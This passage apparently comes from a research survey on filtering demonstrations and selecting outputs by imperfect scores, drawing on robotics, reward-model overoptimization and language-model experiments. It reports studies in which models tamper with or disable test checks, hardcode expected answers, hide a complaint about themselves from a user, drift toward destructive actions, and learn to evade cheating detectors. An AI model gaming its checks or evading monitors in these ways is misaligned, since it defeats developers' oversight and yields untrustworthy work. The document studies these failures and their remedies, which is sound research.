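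Another approach is to test the demonstrated motion itself. *Imitating What Works* (2026) takes grasps and motions from videos of people, simulates a robot performing them, and discards the combinations that fail, such as a grasp that later forces the arm into the table.

Correcting a flawed demonstration can work better than discarding it. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looks for recordings whose written instruction doesn't match what the robot did. Removing them raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, but the robot then placed objects correctly only 40% of the time, apparently because the removed recordings included examples of fine control. Correcting the instructions instead raised average success to 90%.

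### Selecting by a flawed score

In most of these experiments, the researchers select demonstrations using the true reward or an estimate of it, then judge the policy by that same reward. Such a test can show that filtering adds optimization, but it can't show harm from a flawed score. The robot experiments also measure only task success, so a filter that favored rough handling could go unnoticed.

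Kulkarni and colleagues come closer to testing a proxy, because they select demonstrations by motion smoothness and then measure success. On a block-pushing task, training on the smoothest 100 of 200 demonstrations gave 88% success, compared with 68% for all 200 and 59% for random sets of 100. With 25 trials per policy, the 20-point gain over the full dataset amounts to five more successes. On a pick-and-place task, the smoothest half only matched the full dataset, at 76%. Smoothness was a useful proxy here, but the experiment did not test a proxy chosen to be misleading.

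Carey did choose misleading scores. His experiments cover three games, each with a proxy that differs from the true reward:

| Game | Human attempts | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the simulated body leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

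Agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxies exploited them in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

Carey compared these agents with plain clones and with quantilizers. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the methods description lists only values from 0.125 to 0.5. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in every game.

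The quantilizers outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper, although the paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines. In Hopper, true reward peaked at the strictest setting, q = 0.01, and the more lenient quantilizers barely improved on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so true reward was highest with no selection.

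Hopper shows the best case for a mild filter. Among the human attempts, leaning forward correlated with moving well, and the proxy became misleading only when an agent leaned farther than people do. A clone of the top 1% of attempts benefits from that correlation and has little opportunity to lean beyond the human range.

In Mountain Car, stricter filters raised the proxy, but the quantilizers' true reward stayed below the clone's, as would be expected if selection favored cars that linger on the right. In Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where Carey's guarantee for quantilizers applies, stricter filters didn't reliably raise even the proxy. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, so the policy may have had too little to copy. Separating the effect of having too few games from the harm done by a bad score would require comparing each filtered clone with one trained on the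 same number of randomly chosen attempts.

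## Language model experiments on selecting by an imperfect score

Finding the point where selection by a score stops helping requires both the score and the true quality of thousands of outputs. Collecting that many human ratings is expensive, so many language model experiments use two reward models, which are networks that rate a text with a single number. Researchers treat the ratings of a large "gold" model as the true quality, and a smaller "proxy" model is trained on the gold model's labels. They then select more and more strongly by the proxy's rating and track both ratings as the KL divergence from the starting model grows.

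### A true reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built the experiment that later work follows. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered written instructions, and a gold model with 6 billion parameters marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

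With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the early gain faster, and a larger β makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If it peaks at 2 nats, which takes 19 samples, the whole gain is gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

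Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n results using data up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the standard formula for KL divergence gives about 10 nats.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

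Individual answers follow a less regular pattern than the averages. In one example, a small proxy selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picked "A sponge". Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is therefore only a rough substitute for human judgment, and the experiment doesn't measure the gold model's errors.

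Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

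More preference data delays the problem, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ and a dataset of M comparisons, where a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

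Once the KL divergence exceeds the second term, moving farther from the base can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data adds at most 2.3 nats to the useful divergence. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, selecting from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. A formula using log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so this result is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The same pattern appeared with exponential weighting and when noise changed a third of the labels.

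The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which don't use one. It took GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth, and its results followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to results from reinforcement learning.

### Equal KL is not equal optimization

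In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher divergence. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

As in the Gemma runs, some of a policy's divergence can come from changes that don't improve its score. A small, targeted change can also alter its behavior a lot while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but not for ranking different methods by how strongly they optimize.

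Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

#### Supervised and online training

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning kept models closer to their starting point than supervised training did, even though supervised training doesn't pursue a reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

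For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the supervised models on answers from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. They sampled up to 16 answers per question and kept one correct answer, so this was outcome-filtered imitation of a different model. At the same performance on the new task, the supervised models had moved farther from the starting model and lost more of their earlier abilities. The KL divergence on the new task predicted this loss with an R² of 0.96 in a toy image task and 0.71 in language models.

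How far the model drifted from the starting model depended mainly on the source of the training answers. One variant repeatedly sampled answers from the model being trained and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, much as in expert iteration. It stayed about as close to the starting model as full reinforcement learning did. Another variant learned from both good and bad answers taken from outside sources, and it drifted about as far as ordinary supervised training did.

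In the image task, the model sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it answers with any even digit for an even one, or any odd digit for an odd one. A model that spreads its answers equally over the five even digits is 1.61 nats away from one that always answers 0, although both are always right when the digit is even. Supervised training with 0 as the only label forces the model to make this change even though it doesn't improve accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried labels that preserved the starting model's proportions among the correct answers, and supervised training on these caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. An ideal outcome filter on the model's own answers would produce the same labels.

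Later studies support the importance of this match. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. The supervised Qwen model also beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a test outside its training tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found in simulations that supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the starting policy has a single peak, but that reinforcement learning is more robust if the policy has several.

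*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that small learning rates and early stopping usually limit how far supervised training moves a model. In its experiments, safety and helpfulness ratings fell as the divergence per token grew. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model with one old and one new behavior, supervised training on new data alone eliminates the old behavior. But if a fifth of the training data shows the old behavior, the best-fitting policy produces it a fifth of the time.

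But the KL divergence doesn't always predict how much of its earlier ability a model loses. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning model that diverged more than a supervised one but kept more of its earlier ability. *TMS* (2026) proves that if a task's scores lie between 0 and 1, fine-tuning can change the average score by at most √(2 KL), with the divergence measured on that task's prompts. At 0.5 nats this bound reaches 1, the largest change possible, so it is uninformative for larger divergences.

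All these studies measure a model's distance from the starting model, not from the demonstrators, so a model that moves far during supervised training may just be getting closer to the people it copies.

### Filtering, weighting and labeling the same text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several selection rules while training small language models from scratch. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid revealing personal information and to follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line.

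The filter dropped whole documents with poor average scores. Reward-weighted regression weighted each sentence exponentially by its reward, and advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected reward. Conditional training kept all the text at equal weight but placed a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. The model then started from the "good" marker when generating text, so it could learn language from bad sentences without imitating them later.

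Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It gave the best combination of good scores and retained ability in the toxicity task, and one of the best combinations in the other two tasks. Filtering ranked first or second by score in every task. The two weighting methods improved the scores only slightly.

To measure the loss in capability, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the models from the first two tasks on eight tests of language understanding. A network with no pretraining averaged 53.4 on these tests.

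| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| All text, equal weights | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

By this measure, filtering lowered performance by about one point, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. Filtering reduced performance more than any other method on personal information and Python when the measure was how closely a model's text distribution matched that of a much larger model. On a set of programming problems, however, filtering was the only selection method that matched ordinary training when the model had 100 tries at each problem.

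The poor result for reward weighting on toxicity is little evidence about how strong weighting would perform. The reward was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, and β was 1, so a sentence judged certain to be toxic still got 37% as much weight as a clean one. Both weighting methods also used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did on this task, so they made far fewer updates for the same amount of text. On personal information, where the batch sizes were equal, most of the loss in capability disappeared. The large loss on toxicity may therefore come mostly from the training settings.

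Korbak and colleagues scored the generated text with the same tools they used for selection, so their results show that selection improved those scores, but not whether people would find the text equally improved. Adversarial prompts could still get bad text from every model, and the scores kept worsening through ten rounds of attack.

### Light, moderate and heavy selection

The curve for best-of-n roughly shows how much selection is worthwhile. This table gives the gain in true reward, as a share of the highest possible gain, for two hypothetical proxies, one whose curve peaks at 2 nats and a better one whose curve peaks at 6.

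| Selection | KL (nats) | Peak at 2 nats | Peak at 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 52% | 33% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 97% | 73% |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 88% | 95% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 48% | 100% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 8.21 | −5% | 97% |

Light selection achieves much of the available gain. Even with the weaker proxy, selecting somewhat more heavily than is optimal loses little of the gain, but very heavy selection makes the output slightly worse than no selection.

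Gao and colleagues didn't test filters on demonstrations, so we need an assumption to place one in this table. Proxy reward was a better basis than KL for comparing their two methods, so we can match the filter to best-of-n by how much it raises the average score. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the best tenth raises the average about as much as best-of-16, which adds 1.84 nats of KL. The office filter would then be moderate selection, close to the peak for the weaker proxy and well before the peak for the better one.

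Heavy selection can do more harm on real tasks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter language model answer reasoning questions and judged true quality by whether the answer was correct. They used a general-purpose reward model to choose among up to 512 answers, which adds at most 5.2 nats. They also tested a remedy called caution, which trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

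| Selection by | GSM8K (school math) | MATH-500 (harder math) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Under heavy selection by the reward model, accuracy fell from its peak by about a tenth on school math and nine-tenths on mixed reasoning. Caution reduced the losses, although its network had been trained only on GSM8K. The last row shows a rule that picks the most ordinary-looking answer without using the reward model's score. That rule did best on the two less familiar tests, so the reward model's score made selection worse there.

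Other remedies soften the selection instead of correcting the score. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the number of samples or the temperature at which true reward peaks. The search is simple because true reward changes direction at most once, but it requires outputs with known true scores. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored actions with scores that were too high. Soft best-of-n with 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single temperature was best in every setting for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

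These experiments probably make light selection look safer than it is for an arbitrary score. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies to predict the gold model's preferences on answers from the same language model, so it isn't surprising that selecting by them helped at first. A count of closed claims isn't trained to predict true reward. In two of Carey's three games, true reward was highest with no selection, and in the claims office even the first pass of the filter lowers the average true reward.

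## Experiments in which an outcome filter passed on cheating

An outcome filter checks only how an attempt ended, so it drops honest failures and keeps successful cheating. Suppose 100 of the claims in the office lack a document that nobody can supply. The worker leaves 90 of them open and closes the other 10 by inventing the missing figure. A filter that keeps closed claims keeps only those 10, so cheating rises from 10% to 100% of the recordings for such claims.

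For any one task, this kind of filter divides the share of successful cheats by the pass rate. That makes the share 10 times larger for the claims with missing documents, but barely larger for claims that nearly everyone can settle honestly. Cheating can therefore look negligible across a whole dataset even if it is the only example a model gets of what to do when it can't complete a task honestly.

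### 16,000 solutions from a stronger model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task that makes this cheating easy to count. A language model gets a few numbers and must combine them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives two program files, one for the answer and one that checks it, and returns edited versions of both. It can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, which a program can verify exactly. An attempt that earns the proxy reward without the true one counts as cheating.

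Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes tampered with the check when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, or roughly 190, were cheats.

By the measures in earlier sections, this filter barely changed the distribution. It kept 97.5% of the data, so the largest density ratio is 1.03 and the divergence is 0.025 nats. Its effect was much larger on the puzzles that o4-mini failed to solve. The filter dropped about 400 attempts, and if most of them were honest failures, cheating rose from about a third of the attempts on the unsolved puzzles to all of them.

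### What later training did with the cheats

Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, without any cloning, on eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

They then cloned the filtered solutions and ran the same reinforcement learning on puzzles that weren't in the cloning data. After cloning alone, cheating was close to zero. During reinforcement learning it grew steeply in some models, starting within about 100 steps.

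| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Didn't learn to cheat | Peak of 80–90% in training, 96.3% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | Didn't learn to cheat | Peak of 80–90% in training |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Didn't learn to cheat | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Didn't learn to cheat | Near zero |

The model cheated 96.3% of the time when it always picked the most likely next token, and 85% of the time with ordinary random sampling. In the two models that cheated most, the true reward fell as cheating rose, so they were no longer solving puzzles they had been able to solve.

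The earlier results on success conditioning suggest why. One exact round multiplies the rates of cheating and solving by the same factor, because both earn the full proxy reward. If a model cheats 1% of the time, the round raises cheating to only 1.2% on a puzzle it solves 80% of the time, but to 50% on a puzzle it solves 1% of the time. The same network handles both puzzles, so cheating that training strengthens on hard puzzles can spread to easy ones. This account fits the timing in two other models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which began to cheat around when their true reward stopped rising.

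Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a cheat that the model tries. In these runs, the model made eight attempts at each puzzle. If it cheats in 1.2% of attempts, the rate in its training data, it will cheat at least once on about 9% of puzzles. At a rate of one in 100,000 attempts, it will do so on fewer than one puzzle in 10,000.

A low rate of cheating after cloning is therefore weak reassurance, and it is also a poor guide to what happens in later reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that when cheating took off depended on the training recipe and chance as well as the initial rate of cheating. Cheating took off sooner when the model made more attempts per problem.

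Nobody has explained why Llama-3.1-8B resisted, though Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in its earlier training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found large differences between model families. After fine-tuning on some ways of cheating at coding problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated in other ways more often. Qwen 3 models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. Qwen3-8B still learned to cheat in Countdown-Code, but there the demonstrations came from the same task as the later training.

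The demonstrations may also teach a particular method of cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it disabled the check almost every time. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle instead. The two models differ in size, so the comparison is suggestive at best, though o4-mini also disabled the check.

### How much contamination it takes

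The smaller models might have resisted cheating because their training data contained too few cheats. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and repeated the cloning and reinforcement learning with three 3-billion-parameter models.

Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every level of contamination, but it reached that rate sooner when contamination was higher. For the other two models, the level of contamination also affected the final rate. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, they reached between 45% and 52%.

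The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. A dataset of 2,000 examples with a 5% share has 100 cheats, about half as many as the original dataset, yet Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after training on it. The two datasets also differ in size, so the share may not explain the whole difference. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on deliberate data poisoning, where a fixed number of bad examples was enough to poison a model regardless of dataset size.

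### Removing the cheats first

Khalifa and colleagues also used the true reward to remove every cheat from the cloning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning. The model could still tamper with the check, but cheating stayed near zero throughout. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried.

Deleting 1.2% of a dataset changes it by about 0.012 nats. With that small difference in the data they imitated, one model cheated in 96% of its final answers and another hardly cheated at all. The quantilizer's bound still holds, but it covers only the filtered data and a faithful copy of it. Once a developer adds reinforcement learning on an exploitable score, the final rate of cheating can be far higher than any bound on the imitation stage would suggest.

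Cleaning the data requires an exact check of every solution, but only once. The alternative is to catch cheating during reinforcement learning. Subtracting reward for detected cheats brought the cheating rate below 20% and let the true reward keep improving. Telling the model in the prompt not to tamper reduced cheating faster but damaged honest performance, and the stricter of two warnings drove the true reward to zero.

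### Cheating on other coding tasks

The trained models also cheated on tasks outside the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of them problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, with up to three visible tests per problem. A language model judged whether the models had cheated in solutions that passed the visible tests, for example by writing the expected answers straight into the program.

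Among solutions that passed, the cheating rate rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after cloning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates on harder problems from LeetCode were between 10% and 14%.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit the score, since tampering with a check and copying answers from tests are different techniques. This is reasonable, but the new tasks used the same two-file format as the puzzles, and the prompt again tied the reward to passing the tests. The Qwen2.5-Coder-7B result is also weak evidence about filtering, because that model learned to cheat at the puzzles without any cloning. The judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, depending on the model and the task.

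### Earlier experiments with expert iteration

Carson Denison and colleagues had seen this kind of spread in 2024, when they trained language models on a sequence of tasks with exploitable rewards, using expert iteration among other methods. The first tasks rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear, and the models sometimes went on to more serious deception, including tampering with their own reward.

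A forum post, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), describes 15 rounds of expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the highest-scoring of five answers to each prompt. Each round used 100 prompts from each of four sets of multiple-choice tasks. The rewards favored answers that agreed with a user's opinions or mistaken beliefs, or that the grader had said would score highly.

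They then tested the model on four sets of tasks that it hadn't trained on. On average it exploited the reward 2.6 times as often as before. The increase was 19 percentage points when the model chose between a proper program and one that merely fitted some faulty tests, but only 1 point when the model, acting as an email assistant, could hide a complaint about itself from its user.

Some of this increase may come from fine-tuning in general. In a related test, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on answers written to be honest and helpful also made it exploit rewards more often in most settings. A smaller experiment in the post controls for this and uses a plain outcome filter. The researchers collected the model's own answers to questions about opinions, then trained one copy on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unselected answers. The first copy exploited the reward more often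 than the second on every task set except program selection and the email assistant.

At least half of the training prompts in these experiments were exploitable, far more than a developer would normally expect. The experiments show that a model can carry cheating from one task to another, but they provide little evidence about how much cheating a dataset needs to contain. Countdown-Code provides some evidence on this, from a dataset whose 1.2% contamination arose by accident.

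Removing openly harmful examples doesn't prevent the spread either. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks, in which the assistant games a stated measure of quality. The researchers had filtered out harmful replies such as lies and dangerous advice. Models trained on the rest still cheated in new ways and sometimes misbehaved in other respects.

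The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment also suggests how cheating spreads. The model reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. The reward depended only on the answer, but fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the scratchpad as well. Selecting by the answer therefore changed the reasoning too, which after training more often considered what the user believed and how a grader would judge the answer.

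### Correct labels and suspect reasoning

A filter that removes every cheat might still pass on a habit of cheating if the unscored reasoning can carry it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on simple programming problems. Each problem had several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the faulty test as a special case.

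The experiment had three steps:

- The researchers generated solutions under a system prompt, or standing instruction, that urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing in special cases. The model cheated 28% of the time.
- They drew ten solutions to each problem and kept one that didn't cheat. A language model labeled the solutions, and the researchers then read through many of them and removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
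- They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those examples with the system prompt deleted.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the baseline. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the model cheated less, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

So the changed prompt was essential. If the instruction to pass the tests stays in the training example, the model can learn to think hard about the tests when someone tells it to. Without the instruction, the model learns from the same example to think that way by default. If the model with the instruction cheats 28% of the time on every problem, removing the cheats adds only 0.33 nats relative to that model's distribution. But the developer is training the model without the instruction, which was less likely to reason this way to begin with, and the filter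 didn't reduce that difference.

The researchers also considered whether the examples carried a hidden statistical trace of the prompt. Such traces pass mainly between copies of the same model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. After this training, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training on the same solutions with the instruction included. A hidden trace therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

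#### Was the reasoning already suspect?

Readers of the post disagreed about how surprising this was. Some of the reasoning the post quoted was plainly suspicious. In one example, the model considered adding a workaround for the faulty tests and then wrote a correct program. If all the examples looked like that, the model would simply have learned what its training data showed.

The researchers responded by publishing ten random examples. They judged two to be as suspicious as the quoted ones, one borderline and seven innocent. Across the whole training set, the reasoning mentioned the tests in 50% of examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. The labels were therefore right about the programs, but they can be called perfect only if the reasoning doesn't count as behavior, because much of it showed the concern with tests that the system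 prompt had asked for.

One commenter suggested instead that the filter had changed the mix of problems. It would remove most solutions to problems where the model readily cheats, leaving data rich in problems that are hard to cheat on. On those problems, talking about cheating without doing it might be the most cheating-like behavior available, and training would reinforce it. The researchers replied that they had drawn ten solutions per problem, which let them keep an honest one even for many problems with a lot of cheating. If the model cheated 28% of the time on every problem, all ten solutions to a given problem would be cheats only about three times in a million. The rate surely varies between problems, so the reply weakens the commenter's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

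Another commenter objected to the post's claim that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheats. The ordinary training kept the instruction, so it could have taught the model to cheat only when told to, which makes it a weak baseline.

The researchers agreed that it would be valuable to train on the programs alone, with the reasoning deleted, but they hadn't done so. If the model learns to cheat mainly from the reasoning, most of the effect should disappear. They had confirmed the effect only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

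### Other traits that the filter didn't check

Reinforcement learning can similarly increase cheating, even with perfect labels. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved programming problems but could also replace the function that tested its solution. It cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers before training, and cheated in 79% after training without safeguards. When the researchers used exact labels to exclude every successful cheat from training, cheating still rose to 0.9%.

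The labels marked an answer as cheating only if the program was wrong. An answer with a correct program that also tried to replace the test counted as honest, so training kept rewarding it and these attempts became more common. Subtracting reward from answers labeled as cheating avoided this problem, probably because a penalty also discourages behavior that tends to occur alongside cheating. A penalty is less reliable when the labels come from an imperfect detector. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate detectors by exploiting systematic flaws in them.

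A trait can also survive in data that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, then had it plan 400 safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 kinds of words for deletion. They trained a student model on the remaining plans, then tested it on ambiguous tasks where it could either delete something or take a reversible step such as archiving it.

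The student chose the destructive action 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. In a simulation that carried out its actions, 33.9% of its attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% without the training. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave destructive rates between 8.8% and 59.8%. Part of the increase comes from this kind of training in general, since students of a teacher trained on reversible actions changed too. That general effect vanished when the models could investigate before acting, but the effect of the deleting teacher remained.

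The filter may have added a signal of its own. It kept between 64 and 245 of the biased teacher's 400 plans, compared with at least 397 for the control teachers. Keeping 64 of 400 gives a density ratio of 6.25, or 1.83 nats, so cleaning the data also involved a fair amount of selection. Dang and colleagues warn that checking examples one at a time can miss a pattern the filter creates across the whole dataset.

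### Scoring more than the outcome

These cases need different remedies. Countdown-Code's filter used a flawed score, and replacing it with an exact one was enough in the model tested. In the perfect-labels experiment, no outcome score could have helped, because every remaining program was honest. The developer would instead have to score the reasoning, rewrite it or leave it out.

In one task from *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), each math problem contained its own answer, disguised as an identification number. A model could copy the answer and write plausible reasoning to go with it, and a filter on correct answers would keep the response. To find out which answers were copied, the researchers replaced the hidden number with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right.

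A language model used as a monitor often missed cheating when it read the reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead computed how training on each piece of reasoning would change the model's parameters. They sorted these changes into two clusters and had a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which cluster was cheating. On programming tasks, this method had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cheats and false alarms, of about 80%, compared with about 10% for the monitor.

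They then added the cluster score to an ordinary outcome filter, which kept sampled solutions with correct answers for fine-tuning. The resulting models cheated less and did better on the real task, closing part of the gap with models trained on problems without hidden answers.

But a score for the reasoning is still a proxy, and selecting by it favors whatever it fails to detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows this with detectors that recognize only some forms of cheating. When the researchers filtered out the detected cheats during reinforcement learning, the models kept cheating, almost entirely in forms the detectors missed.

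## What deployed systems show

Developers of commercial language models combine outcome filtering with other kinds of training and publish only some of the details. Their reports show that filtering is common, and some give enough detail to calculate how much optimization it adds. The effect of filtering on the finished model is much harder to determine. In one early case, outside observers attributed a model's behavior to the wrong kind of training.

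### The case of text-davinci-002

In 2022 OpenAI offered text-davinci-002, a language model it had tuned to follow instructions. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that the model's answers were strangely uniform. Its reply to "Are bugs real?" was almost always that there is no one answer, and it often assigned more than 99% probability to the next word. When the researcher changed words partway through a reply, the text usually returned to nearly the same ending.

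When the model was asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, its most likely answer was also usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. An older model without this tuning, davinci, spread probability fairly evenly across the numbers.

The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then use reinforcement learning to raise its score. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had described RLHF in its paper on instruction-following models, and had mentioned only in a side note on its website that the versions it sold used a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that its labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The training was therefore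 behavior cloning, with an outcome filter on the model outputs.

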